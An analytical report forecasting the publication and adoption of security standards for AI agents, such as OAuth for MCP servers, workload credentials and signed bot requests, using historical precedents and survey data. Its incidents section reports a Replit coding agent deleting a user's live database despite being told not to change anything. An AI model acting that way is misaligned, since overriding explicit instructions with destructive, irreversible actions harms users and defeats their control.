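Passkeys come into use only when a website offers them and a user sets one up. Growth was slow until Apple, Google and Microsoft agreed in May 2022 to let passkeys move between a person's devices. In October 2025 the FIDO Alliance published combined figures from companies including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. About 93% of their accounts could use a passkey, 36% had one, and 26% of sign-ins used one. A forecaster who counted availability as adoption would have concluded that the transition was almost complete. These companies promote passkeys heavily, so the share across all websites must be lower.

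DNSSEC has the weakest incentives. A domain owner who signs gains little unless visitors' networks check the signatures, and a network operator who checks them gains little while few domains are signed. Both take on a new risk, because an expired signature can make a working website unreachable. Checking spread further than signing because a few large operators, including Google's public DNS service, could turn it on for many users at once.

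The organisations that run the Dutch (.nl) and Swedish (.se) domains gave discounts to companies that sell domain names for signing them with the security protocol DNSSEC. Taejoong Chung and colleagues found in 2017 that about half of the domains under .nl and .se were signed, compared with around 1% under .com. The protocol was the same everywhere, so the discounts probably explain most of the gap.

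| Standard | Who does the work | Who benefits | Who can compel or pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLS 1.3 | A few browser makers and hosting companies | Website owners and visitors | The hosts can turn it on for everyone |
| DMARC | Every organisation that sends email | Recipients, and companies that criminals impersonate | Large mailbox providers can reject mail |
| Passkeys | Each website, then each user | Both, through fewer stolen accounts | Device makers can prompt users; websites can require it |
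| DNSSEC | Domain owners and network operators | Visitors, if both sides take part | Registries can offer discounts |

A security standard that is easy to deploy still needs pressure to become widely used. HSTS, published in November 2012, takes one line of configuration and tells browsers to use only encrypted connections to a site. HTTP Archive's *Security*, a survey from about 13 years later, found it on 36% of pages loaded on mobile devices. By contrast, 98.8% of mobile requests used HTTPS. *Security* attributes this partly to browsers warning users about unencrypted sites.

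### Which RFCs get deployed

These four standards are all famous, but many RFCs never see much use. McQuistin and colleagues tried to predict which ones do, using data on 8,711 RFCs, 4,512 authors and 2.4 million emails from IETF mailing lists. The median time to produce an RFC has risen since 2001, along with the number of drafts per RFC. But RFCs hadn't become longer, and none of the study's measures of complexity correlated strongly with production time. McQuistin and colleagues suspect that more discussion is part of the reason, since each RFC now generates more email.

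The deployment model was based on 251 RFCs from 1983 to 2011 that experts had already labelled as successfully deployed or not. Full data existed for 155 of them. The best version, a decision tree, had an AUC of 0.84, meaning it would rank a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 84% of the time. A model using an earlier set of features had an AUC of 0.62 on the same documents.

RFCs were more likely to succeed if they replaced an earlier version of a protocol or were soon cited by other RFCs. Success was also more common when only the two ends of a connection had to change, and less common when the whole internet might have to (an unbounded scope). On the usual reading of the model's coefficients, an unbounded scope cut the odds of deployment to about a third. About 57% of the 155 RFCs were successes, judging from the score for always guessing "deployed", so cutting the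 odds to a third would lower the chance of success from 57% to about 30%.

How long an RFC took to publish had no statistically significant effect on whether it was deployed, so slow publication alone is not a reason to forecast a lower chance of use for an agent standard.

The exact numbers are weak evidence because the researchers started with 177 features for 155 documents, which makes chance findings likely even after they removed most of the features. The labels also stop at 2011, before a few cloud companies could deploy a protocol to much of the web. The finding about scope is easier to trust because TLS 1.3 and DNSSEC fit it well. An OAuth login for an MCP server involves the client, the server and an authorization server, so it is fairly close to the favourable case. Delegation in the Lisbon example is closer to the unfavourable case because the travel agent, the booking service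 and the hotel must all support the same method before the woman benefits.

### How many MCP servers use OAuth

The widely repeated figure that 8.5% of MCP servers use OAuth comes from Astrix, a company that sells security for agents. For *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), published in October 2025, Astrix found 5,205 code repositories on GitHub and had a language model read each one's README file, which explains how to install and use the software. About 30% were not real servers. The report found that 53% of servers relied on static API keys or access tokens, and another 26.4% mentioned credentials that the model couldn't classify. Among servers with a known type of credential, OAuth's share is about 14%.

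The survey mostly measured which credentials a server needs to reach the service behind it, such as a GitHub account, whereas the forecasting question is about how a server checks the agents that call it. A server could require OAuth from its callers and still use a static key for the service behind it. One reason static keys persist is that many of the services people want to connect to agents don't support OAuth (Trail of Bits, *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP*, 2025), so a server's developer can't replace those keys alone.

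Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, tested running servers instead. They used two search engines for internet-connected devices to find 28,715 candidates, sent each one MCP's opening message, and confirmed 7,973 live servers:

| How the server checks callers | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No authentication | 3,233 | 40.55% |
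| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Static token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

The two studies counted different things, so the rise from 8.5% to 30% is not a trend. OAuth accounts for 51% of the servers that restrict access, but the forecasting question also covers open servers. Most of the open servers the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one was a company's internal customer database, which let anyone read more than 5,000 records.

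*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), a third study, by an independent researcher, found a much lower rate of OAuth use. Padilla confirmed 640 servers in July 2026 and tested 414 of them for security flaws. Of those tested, 91.8% had no OAuth. Servers that let strangers in are easier to test, so the sample probably overrepresents them. It is also too small to settle the forecasting question, which requires at least 1,000 servers. Padilla's most useful finding for forecasters is how quickly servers disappear. Of 464 servers confirmed in one scan, 41.6% were missing from the next, about three days later.

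Using OAuth doesn't make a server secure. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 OAuth servers in depth and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in all. Problems with dynamic client registration, which MCP has since deprecated, affected 96.6% of the servers. As with DMARC's "none" policy, the adoption figure will overstate how well servers are protected.

For OAuth to pass 50% by the second half of 2027, its share must rise about 20 points in roughly a year and a half, or just over one point a month. DMARC gained a little under one point a month after the Google and Yahoo rule, and TLS 1.3 gained 1.7 a month on popular websites in 2019. The required pace is possible, but no gatekeeper yet makes public MCP servers use OAuth. Because servers turn over rapidly, most of those running in late 2027 will be new. Better defaults in development kits and hosting platforms could therefore raise the share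 quickly, but new demonstrations will keep adding open servers to the count. A reasonable starting estimate of the chance that OAuth passes 50% in time is about 25%.

### Card networks and shopping platforms

Payment companies have the clearest way to compel agents to identify themselves, because they decide who bears the loss from a fraudulent purchase. They all launched agent schemes in 2025:

| Scheme | Launch | What it provides |
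|---|---|---|
| Mastercard Agent Pay | April 2025 | Card tokens tied to a particular agent |
| Visa Intelligent Commerce | April 2025 | Card tokens for agents, with spending limits that the user sets |
| Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | September 2025 | Signed records of what the user authorized |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol (OpenAI and Stripe) | September 2025 | A common way for an agent to complete a merchant's checkout |
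| Visa Trusted Agent Protocol | October 2025 | Signatures that let a merchant recognise an approved agent |

AP2 comes closest to solving the payment part of the Lisbon trip. Before the woman goes offline, she signs a "mandate" that says what the agent may buy, such as a refundable room for under €900. The agent presents the mandate with the purchase, and the merchant and the card issuer can check it. If the agent books the €1,400 suite anyway, the signed mandate is evidence that she didn't approve it. The mandate doesn't cover what the agent may read from the calendar provider, so it could replace only part of a general delegation standard.

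Several of these schemes may converge. In spring 2026 the FIDO Alliance began work on standards for agent authentication and payments, and the contributions included AP2 and a related Mastercard design. The alliance also brought the large device makers together on passkeys, which then took years to become common.

Early use was tiny: Visa reported in December 2025 that it and its partners had completed hundreds of purchases by agents, while its network handles more than 600 million payments a day. The number has surely grown since. Mastercard planned to enable all its US cardholders by the end of 2025, but this measures how many people could use the scheme, just as the 93% figure for passkeys measures how many accounts could have one. OpenAI launched its ChatGPT checkout with US sellers on Etsy. In March 2026 it said it would let merchants use their own checkouts and focus on helping people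 find products.

None of the launches set a deadline for merchants to take part. The US change to chip cards shows how such a deadline can affect adoption. From October 2015, if someone used a counterfeit copy of a chip card at a shop without a chip reader, the shop or its bank usually bore the loss instead of the card issuer. Three years later, about two-thirds of US shops accepted chip cards, according to Visa. Petrol stations, where new pumps are expensive, got extensions until April 2021.

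A similar rule for agents could make merchants bear any loss from unsigned agent purchases they accept. It would be cheaper to follow than the chip rule, because online shops would need new software, most of which a few payment companies could supply. But card networks have little reason to impose the rule while agents make so few purchases, since merchants might simply block agents.

### Signed requests from bots

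Content networks such as Cloudflare and Akamai could require agents that never buy anything to follow a security standard, because these networks already decide which automated visitors to let through. Bots made 35.5% of requests on Cloudflare's network in the third quarter of 2026, up from 30.1% a year earlier, according to TechnologyChecker. Most of those bots aren't AI agents, but website operators often can't tell which ones are.

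Web Bot Auth, which Cloudflare proposed in May 2025, would let a website verify which operator's agent sent a request. The operator publishes a public key at a web address, and the agent signs each request with the matching private key. The website, or the network in front of it, fetches the public key and checks the signature. An impostor who copies the agent's name still can't produce its signature. The signature doesn't show which user the agent is acting for or what that user allowed.

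OpenAI was signing its ChatGPT agent's requests by the summer of 2025. Amazon added signing to its browser for agents that autumn, and Visa based its Trusted Agent Protocol on the same method. The IETF set up a working group for the method in 2025, so companies were using it well before any RFC. No one appears to have published the share of agent requests that carry a signature. Cloudflare could publish it, and it would be the best early measure of adoption.

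The incentives to adopt agent signing look more like those for TLS 1.3 than those for DNSSEC. A few companies operate the most popular agents, a few networks can check signatures for millions of websites, and an agent benefits as soon as one large network treats it better for signing.

### Could gatekeepers shut out small agents?

In August 2025 a blog post titled "The Web Does Not Need Gatekeepers" attacked Cloudflare's plan to keep a list of approved signed agents. The post argued that nobody should have to register with one company to use the open web, and that agents should prove their identity and authority through open protocols. A student who builds an AI travel agent can create a key in seconds, but the key is of little use if websites admit only agents on a list that OpenAI and Amazon joined first.

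Supporters of signing can answer that the present system is worse for the student. Websites often screen bots by internet address, which favours large companies with stable, well-known addresses. A signature costs almost nothing and would let a small agent build a reputation that it keeps when it changes hosts. This is a good argument for the protocol, but not for a private list of who may enter. Email is a discouraging precedent, since people who run small mail servers have long complained that large providers reject their messages even when they follow the rules.

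Websites might also use identification to exclude competitors. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose browser included an agent that could shop on Amazon for users, and accused it of disguising the agent as an ordinary visitor. Perplexity replied that an agent acting for a customer should have the same access as the customer. If every agent signed its requests, a shop could block its rivals' agents without going to court. Agents that expect to be blocked therefore have a reason not to sign, which could limit adoption.

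A threshold like Gmail's would reduce the harm. Gatekeepers could require signatures only from operators that send many requests, and leave small agents under the ordinary limits for unknown visitors. This rule would still cover most agent traffic if a few companies produce most of it.

### How much time to allow for adoption

The intervals below are judgements based on the nearest precedents. They start when a usable version of the standard is published, which may be a draft or a vendor release.

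| Standard and denominator | Nearest precedent | Time to 10% | Time to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed requests, as a share of AI agent requests to large content networks | TLS 1.3 | 1 to 2 years | 2 to 4 years |
| Workload credentials, as a share of agents on the largest cloud platforms | TLS 1.3, with slower customers | 1 to 2 years | 3 to 5 years |
| Delegation across organisations, as a share of handovers between companies, if payment or content networks require it | DMARC after 2024, chip cards | 2 to 3 years | 4 to 7 years |
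| The same, if nobody requires it | DNSSEC | About 10 years | Possibly never |

The second row will be hard to check, because workload credentials mostly travel inside private networks that outsiders can't scan. A forecaster would have to rely on figures from cloud companies, which may count agents that could use a credential instead of those that do.

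## The pace of agent deployment

If signed requests take two to four years to cover half of agent traffic, the agents sending them by then will be very different from those of December 2026. How different depends on how quickly companies deploy agents and how quickly the agents improve. The data on both are poor, but they suggest that agents' abilities are growing several times faster than business use.

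### How many firms use agents

The main official surveys measure AI use in general and don't count agents separately. Their figures still give a rough upper limit on agent use, since any firm that runs agents is using AI. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that the share of US businesses using AI stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026. Statistics Canada found a similar share, which had tripled from 6.1% in two years. In ONS data for June 2026, large language models, the kind of AI behind most agents, were the most widely used type of AI in British businesses.

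AI adoption figures depend on how the survey question is worded. The Next Web's *UK businesses have tripled their AI adoption* puts UK adoption at 35% for any kind of AI, about twice the figure for language models. US figures from before and after November 2025 are not directly comparable. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that the Census Bureau broadened its question that month from AI used to produce goods or services to AI used in any business function.

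Counting firms also understates how many people work where AI is used, because large firms adopt it first. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of US firms used AI around the end of 2025, and that those firms employed 32% of workers. But 57% of these firms used it in three or fewer business functions.

Most figures on agent deployment come from companies with something to sell. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, found that the share of organisations scaling agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year among those with revenues above $1 billion, but stayed at 22% among smaller ones. EconoTimes' *Genpact Survey Finds AI Use Far Exceeds Financial Tracking* (2026) reports a much higher figure from Genpact, though only 20% of respondents said their organisations used agents broadly and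 consistently.

| Measured by | What it sells | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Census Bureau | Nothing | US businesses using any AI | 17–20% |
| Statistics Canada | Nothing | Canadian businesses using AI to produce goods or services | 19.2% |
| ONS | Nothing | UK businesses with 10 or more employees using large language models | 18% |
| McKinsey (Tinkoff and colleagues) | Consulting | Large organisations scaling agents | 40% |
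| McKinsey (Tinkoff and colleagues) | Consulting | Smaller organisations scaling agents | 22% |
| Genpact (EconoTimes) | AI services | Respondents with agents in production | 79% |

Most of the difference between 79% and 20% probably comes from who answered. National statistics include small builders and restaurants, while a vendor's survey reaches people who already have an AI budget. Based on the official figures, fewer than one in five US firms appear to have run agents in early 2026. The share could plausibly be two in five among the largest firms, whose systems other companies' agents most often need to reach.

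### Tool servers and web traffic

Downloads of MCP's development kits give a faster but less reliable signal. Noqta's *MCP Hits 79K GitHub Stars* (2026) quoted 97 million a month in February, which fits the fourfold rise that Anthropic reported by the summer. But old figures keep circulating, and gentic.news' *MCP Hits 10K Servers, 97M Monthly SDK Downloads by May 2026* still used the February one three months later. Some articles also describe the figure as 97 million installs, an error that AlgeriaTech's *From Experimental Spec to Infrastructure Layer* corrects to monthly downloads.

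Counts of servers also vary. Anthropic counted more than 10,000 active public servers, according to gentic.news. SkillsIndex, a directory of AI tools, listed 4,330 in June in *MCP & AI Dev Tools by the Numbers* and said that nobody has a complete count. The most trustworthy count is from Zhou and colleagues, who contacted servers and confirmed that 7,973 were live. A public scan can't reach servers inside company networks, so the true total must be higher.

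The most quoted claim about web traffic is that bots now make more requests than people. IBM's *The web's top user?* reports that bots made 57.6% of requests in Cloudflare's June 2026 data. VPNCentral's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare's Web Page Traffic Data* explains that this counts only requests for web pages. The narrower scope probably explains why TechnologyChecker, also using Cloudflare's data, put the bot share at 35.5% that summer.

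Most of these bots are not agents acting for a user. AI bots of every kind averaged only 4.2% of page requests in 2025, according to VPNCentral. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* reports that 52% of crawler requests in June 2026 were for training AI models.

Companies that sell bot detection have tried to measure agent traffic separately from other bot traffic. HUMAN Security found that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew 7,851% in a year, or about eightyfold (Fortune, 2026). The base must have been tiny, since training crawlers still made up 67.5% of AI-driven traffic. Akamai saw total AI bot traffic grow 1.42 times in late 2025 while agent traffic fell. The two companies have different customers and recognise agents in different ways, and an agent that drives an ordinary browser is hard to recognise. Nobody can reliably say what share of web traffic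 agents produce until more of them sign their requests.

### How fast agents' abilities are growing

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of tasks that AI agents can finish. It times human experts on a set of tasks and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that this "time horizon" measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can run unsupervised. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with answers that a program can check.

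METR updated the measure on 20 November 2026 with longer and more open-ended tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

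If the length doubles every d months, then over t months it grows by a factor of:

**2^(t/d)**

At one doubling every 3.6 months, a 40-month standards process, the average in Huitema's 2018 sample, covers 11.1 doublings, or growth of about 2,200 times. A six-month vendor release cycle like MCP's covers 1.7 doublings. The table also includes two longer doubling times, the four months METR found before the update and about seven months, which matches the trend from 2019 to 2025.

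| Doubling time | Doublings in 40 months | Growth | Doublings in 6 months | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 11.1 | About 2,200 times | 1.7 | 3.2 times |
| 4 months | 10 | About 1,000 times | 1.5 | 2.8 times |
| 7 months | 5.7 | About 50 times | 0.9 | 1.8 times |

At the top row's rate, tasks that start at a 40-hour week would reach about 88,000 hours by spring 2030, or 44 years of one person's work. That extrapolation is too long to take literally. But even the slowest row gives tasks of about a year's work, which is enough to conclude that agents will change a great deal while a working group is writing a standard.

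METR's estimate of the doubling time is more robust than its estimates of the time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

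A more serious doubt is whether the trend applies to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark extrapolations with OpenAI and Google data on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, an extrapolation for September 2026 gave a time horizon of 26.7 hours. This was 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. The exact ratios mean little because the comparison mixes different tasks and ways of judging success, but METR's own results also support this doubt. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

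The number of firms using AI may matter as much for standards as what the best agent can do, and it grows far more slowly. The share of Canadian businesses using AI rose from 6.1% to 19.2% in 24 months, doubling every 14 or 15 months. At that pace the share would pass 100% within 40 months, so growth has to slow. An agent standard that takes 40 months could therefore arrive when most firms already use some AI and are somewhat used to giving it access.

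### Which parts of a specification age

Longer tasks strain a specification mainly by breaking its assumptions about the user. An agent that books one meeting can ask for approval while its user watches. If an agent works five times as fast as a person, a task that would take a person 40 hours takes it eight, by which time an access token may have expired and the user may be asleep. OAuth's refresh tokens let a program get new access tokens without asking the user again. But they extend the original permission, and after eight hours the agent may need permission for something the user never considered.

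More capable agents may also split a job among dozens of sub-agents. A format that lists one user and one agent works for the calendar step of the Lisbon trip. It is less useful if the travel agent starts 40 short-lived copies to compare hotels, each of which needs less authority than its parent. Consent screens, fixed lists of permissions and limits on the length of a delegation chain are therefore most likely to need rewriting. A design for one style of use can quickly become a burden, as MCP's sessions did, and the maintainers removed those after less than two years.

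Standards for proving identity go out of date more slowly. A service checks a signature against a public key in the same way whether the caller is a payroll program or an agent that can do a year's work. The signature algorithm may need replacing, as the move to post-quantum cryptography shows, but a well-designed format allows for that. Revocation standards also last, because whoever grants access will always need a way to end it. Revocation becomes more valuable as agents work for longer, because something has more time to go wrong before a token expires.

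OAuth 2.0 is good evidence that a slow process can produce a durable standard. It dates from 2012, long before today's agents, and still handles the single-agent steps of the trip. The WIMSE credentials should last too, because they cover only how a workload proves its identity. A protocol for sessions between agents depends much more on how agents work when it is written, and a group that keeps updating its design as agents change may never finish.

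### Three incidents

In August 2025, attackers used stolen OAuth tokens from Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites, to export data from its customers' Salesforce accounts. Google's security researchers estimated that the attack may have reached more than 700 organisations. The attackers had taken these bearer tokens from Drift's cloud systems. Two existing standards would have made the stolen tokens useless without a private key: DPoP, published as an RFC almost two years earlier, and an alternative based on TLS certificates, published as an RFC more than five years earlier.

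That protection depends on where the company keeps the key. An intruder who could copy the tokens might also have copied an ordinary key file, so Drift would have needed to keep its keys in hardware that doesn't release them. With that precaution, an existing standard would probably have stopped most of the theft. Revocation worked, but Salesloft (Drift's owner) and Salesforce didn't cancel the tokens until 20 August, 12 days after the export began.

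In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a software entrepreneur's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The entrepreneur, Jason Lemkin, was using the agent to build an application and had told it not to change anything. He was later able to restore the data. The agent had excessive permissions, so it could delete the database without a stolen credential. Ordinary database permissions could have prevented this, and least privilege has been in NIST's catalogue of controls for many years. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones.

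Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, exposed about 1.5 million of the agents' API tokens soon after it launched in January 2026. Researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, found that anyone could read the site's database and could have used the tokens to post as those agents. Basic access rules on the database would have prevented the exposure. The site could also have had agents sign their requests, using a method that has been an RFC since February 2024. Its database would then have held only public keys, which can't be used to impersonate agents.

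In all three cases the necessary standard or control existed, but somebody had not used it or had not used it well. This is still common. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) links to another VentureBeat survey in which 22 of 37 companies that enforce permissions for agents still had agents sharing credentials.

We can't tell from three well-known cases what share of all harm comes from missing standards. The cases are also biased towards familiar failures, because few agents yet pass authority through several companies. If the hotel agent booked the wrong suite, the dispute might never become public. But an earlier RFC on delegation would not have prevented any of these incidents, so for the harm seen so far, adoption dates matter more than ratification dates.

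### Does caution close the gap?

Companies that worry about security or liability may delay deploying agents until better standards exist. Deployment would then slow where the standards are weakest, and the gap between deployment and standards would partly close without action by the IETF.

Plumb reports the best evidence on the pace of agent deployment. In July 2026, 75% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents said they let agents make some changes to live systems without human review, or planned to within a year. In August, 56% said so. The share expecting to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42% over the same period. Respondents had reason to be careful, since 61% of those whose organisations test agents before release said an agent had passed the tests and then caused a failure that customers saw.

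A change that large in one month is suspicious. The two surveys reached different, self-selected groups of VentureBeat readers and panel members, and the August sample had only 140 people. The figure also fell among senior buyers alone, from 88% to 61%, so the different mix of job titles doesn't explain the change. Other differences between the groups could, and the survey didn't establish why respondents had become more cautious.

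Other data fit the argument less well. Tinkoff and colleagues found that large organisations, which have the most to lose from a lawsuit, expanded their use of agents the most. Smaller organisations did not expand theirs, but cost could also explain this, because about 20% of all respondents said that operating costs limited their use of AI.

Caution seems to limit what agents may do alone more than whether companies use them. This closes part of the gap for purchases and changes to live systems, where a person can approve each action. It helps much less with reading data, which companies often allow without review and which was all the attackers needed in the Drift case. Human approval also gets weaker as requests multiply. If caution is holding back deployment, a good standard will ease some of that caution, so deployment could speed up just as companies are starting to install the standard.

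### How earlier forecasts went wrong

Recent forecasts of AI capabilities have mostly been too low. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who later joined METR, gave a median of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. Within two months she wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), because a new model had already reached an estimated 12 hours, up from about five. METR's November result of about a working week is close to her 80th percentile. She had given a result that high about a one-in-five chance, so her forecast was not unreasonable, but the "again" in her title suggests that she tends to underestimate progress.

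Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, also underestimated how quickly bots would overtake people in web traffic. He first expected it to happen at the end of 2027, then in early 2027. It happened in June 2026, and IBM quotes him as saying "that happened faster than I predicted."

Forecasts about organisations have erred in the other direction. A paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, summarised by TechInformed, compared firms' plans to use AI with what they did six months later. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25%, but it grew by 14%. Their later forecasts were much more accurate. At the end of 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were, although the Census Bureau changed its question that November, which makes the close match less impressive. Firms' predictions about jobs were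 worse, as Tinkoff and colleagues found that about twice as many respondents had expected AI to shrink their workforce as later reported that it had.

These are only a few forecasts, but they suggest treating AI benchmark results differently from changes in how companies work. An RFC depends on people reading drafts and agreeing, which is much closer to a company changing its habits than to a model passing a test. Surprising benchmark results are therefore probably weak evidence for bringing forward the dates for standards.

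## A worked forecast with dated windows

Counted from 6 December 2026, the time until a standard is in wide use has four parts:

**T = S + R + E + U**

S is the time until the working group submits the draft to the IESG. R is the review time from submission to approval, and E is the editing time from approval to publication. U is the time from publication until a chosen share of systems use the standard. U can be negative if the chosen share is low enough, since TLS 1.3 was on more than 10% of popular websites before its RFC came out.

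### The workload credentials draft by hand

The question about the WIMSE credentials draft resolves yes only if the draft gets through parts S, R and E by 31 December 2027. The table gives three possible lengths for each part, in months. The probabilities in the column headings are judgements, and the lengths are rounded from the measured cases in the last column.

| Part | Quick (30%) | Typical (40%) | Slow (30%) | Measured cases |
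|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submission (S) | 2 | 4 | 10 | WIMSE's practices document took about 8 months from last call to an area director; the same pace would get the credentials draft there in March 2027 |
| Review (R) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 3 to 4 months on average in the 2018 sample, counted from the IETF-wide last call; 8 for DPoP, counted from submission |
| Editing (E) | 3 | 4 | 8 | 3 months for RFC 8441; 3 to 4 on average in 2018; about 11 for OAuth's guidance on browser-based applications |

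There is some reason to worry about submission. Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho's *Workload Identity Practices* (2026) had a shepherd three days after its 10 April 2026 revision, according to its document history. Campbell and colleagues' draft still had no shepherd five weeks after its latest revision on 30 October. The IETF meeting in November may have distracted the chairs, or they may expect another revision. On the other hand, according to the IETF minutes, when one of the chairs asked in July whether the draft needed a fresh start or a clean-up, Campbell said a clean-up.

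The typical figures add up to 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 months, or 6 December 2027, which is just inside the deadline. The draft still has no better than an even chance of making it, because each part might finish one or two months early but could run four to six months late.

If the three parts are independent, there is a 0.7³ = 34.3% chance that none is slow, in which case the draft always meets the deadline. It also meets the deadline if submission and review are both quick and editing is slow (2 + 2 + 8 = 12 months), which has a 0.3³ = 2.7% chance. Every other combination takes at least 13 months, so the total chance of meeting the deadline is 37.0%. The median over all 27 combinations is 14 months, two months more than the sum of the typical figures.

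The parts are not independent, however. The credentials draft depends on three unfinished documents, and each shares at least one author with it, so a busy month for one person can delay several texts. Reviewers overlap too, as at least two of the people who offered in July to read the HTTP signatures draft also offered to read the identifier draft. Reviewers' attention can also easily go elsewhere. Of the 40 messages to the group's mailing list that an IETF (2026) index shows from 28 August to 8 September, seven were about the last call on HTTP signatures, and 14 were about one new idea for tying permissions to particular tool calls.

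A simple way to include this is to suppose that in one case out of four, a common cause makes all three parts quick, all typical or all slow. In those cases the chance of meeting the deadline is 70%:

0.75 × 37.0% + 0.25 × 70% = 45.3%

Correlation improves the draft's chances because when delays tend to happen together, more of them fall on the same drafts and more drafts have no delay at all. But the chance that all three parts are slow, for a total of 26 months, also rises, from 2.7% to 9.5%.

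The forecast needs two more adjustments, both based on judgement. The draft has perhaps an 8% chance of never being published, far below the 30% for an average two-year-old draft, because it has been through last call and its authors are still working on it. There is also perhaps a 10% chance that it misses the deadline only because it has to wait for one of its references, such as the mutual TLS or identifier draft, neither of which had a last call on record by October.

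45.3% × 0.92 × 0.90 = 37%

This happens to match the figure for independent parts. The estimate from the draft's age and stage was about 45%. The two methods share several inputs, so their rough agreement is only weak confirmation. The result is also sensitive to the chances in the table. If each part had a 20% chance of being slow instead of 30%, with the difference added to the typical case, the result would be 49%.

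Without the adjustment for references, the same calculation gives a 10% chance of publication within about 8 months, a 50% chance within 14 and a 90% chance within 26. Waiting for references probably delays the first two dates by a month, to September 2027 and March 2028. The 90% date is February 2029, but the table has no case slower than that, so mid-2029 is a safer end for the interval.

Use can begin before publication. Schwenkschuster told the July meeting that the SPIFFE project had already adopted the draft's token format, so July 2026 is a fair date for the first usable version. If workload credentials then take three to five years to cover half of the agents on the largest cloud platforms, they will reach that share between mid-2029 and mid-2031. That puts U 16 to 40 months after the median publication date. Counting the three to five years from publication instead would give 2031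 to 2033, about two years too late.

### Forecasts for the six questions

| Question and deadline | Chance by the deadline | Median date | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload credentials, end of 2027 | 37% | March 2028 | September 2027 to mid-2029 |
| Agent architecture document (AIMS), end of 2028 | 30% | Late 2029 | Spring 2028 to never |
| OAuth extension across organisations, end of 2029 | 10% | Early 2033 | Late 2029 to never |
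| Agent communication protocol, end of 2030 | 16% | Late 2033 | Early 2030 to never |
| NIST practice guide, end of 2028 | 15% | Mid-2031 | Autumn 2028 to never |
| Majority use of OAuth, second half of 2027 | 25% | Spring 2029 | Mid-2027 to never |

"Never" means there is more than a 10% chance that the event never happens. The next table separates the measured starting points from the adjustments, which are all based on judgement.

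| Question | Reference class (measured) | Adjustment (judgement) | Largest doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload credentials | Stage lengths for the practices document, DPoP and the 2018 RFCs | Chances of quick and slow stages; correlation; unfinished references | Whether mutual TLS and the identifier will be ready |
| AIMS | Newly adopted IETF drafts | 6 months earlier for an explanatory document, 6 months later for the dispute over terms | Whether the group can agree on which agents are workloads |
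| OAuth extension | OAuth drafts, from adoption | 9 months later for security analysis; 40% chance of adoption by mid-2027 | Whether a suitable draft will name AI agents in its abstract |
| Communication protocol | New protocols such as Token Binding and TLS 1.3 | 6 months later for disputed terms; 75% chance of a charter by mid-2027 | Whether MCP and A2A developers want it |
| NIST guide | Four finished NCCoE projects | Start in mid-2027; 70% chance of any final guide | Whether the centre will choose another kind of output |
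| OAuth majority | One scan of 7,973 servers and the growth of DMARC | Growth of 0.6 points a month | How many new servers will be open demonstrations |

For AIMS, the two adjustments cancel out, so the base rate applies. It passes 50% a little over three years after adoption, in late 2029.

The OAuth group first has to adopt a draft of the extension. If it adopted a suitable one in mid-2027, 30 months would remain until the deadline, or 21 after allowing nine for security analysis. A quarter of the 2018 sample went from adoption to publication within 21 months, and 77% of the OAuth group's completed drafts became RFCs, so the chance would be 0.25 × 0.77 = 19%. Multiplying by the 40% chance of adoption gives about 8%. The other two percentage points in the forecast allow for the group rewriting a document it has already adopted so that it covers agents from other organisations. The median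 publication date is late because the draft has only about a 60% chance of ever becoming an RFC, so reaching 50% means counting most of the successful outcomes, including slow ones.

The communication protocol needs a chartered group, a document that succeeds and work fast enough to finish in time. If the chances of these are 75%, 70% and 30%, the combined chance is 0.75 × 0.70 × 0.30, or about 16%. The 30% is low because a new protocol takes about four years from its first draft, and a group chartered in mid-2027 would have three and a half. This forecast is linked to the one for workload credentials. At the end of the July WIMSE meeting, a speaker recorded as Charles (presumably Charles Eckel, the area director) told the group to concentrate on its last calls, because the communication protocol was supposed to reuse much of the group's work.

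The previous estimate of early 2031 for the NIST guide assumes that the guide will be published. The chance that it won't be moves the median later, and the plan to publish in stages moves it earlier. The revised median of mid-2031 is a compromise between the two.

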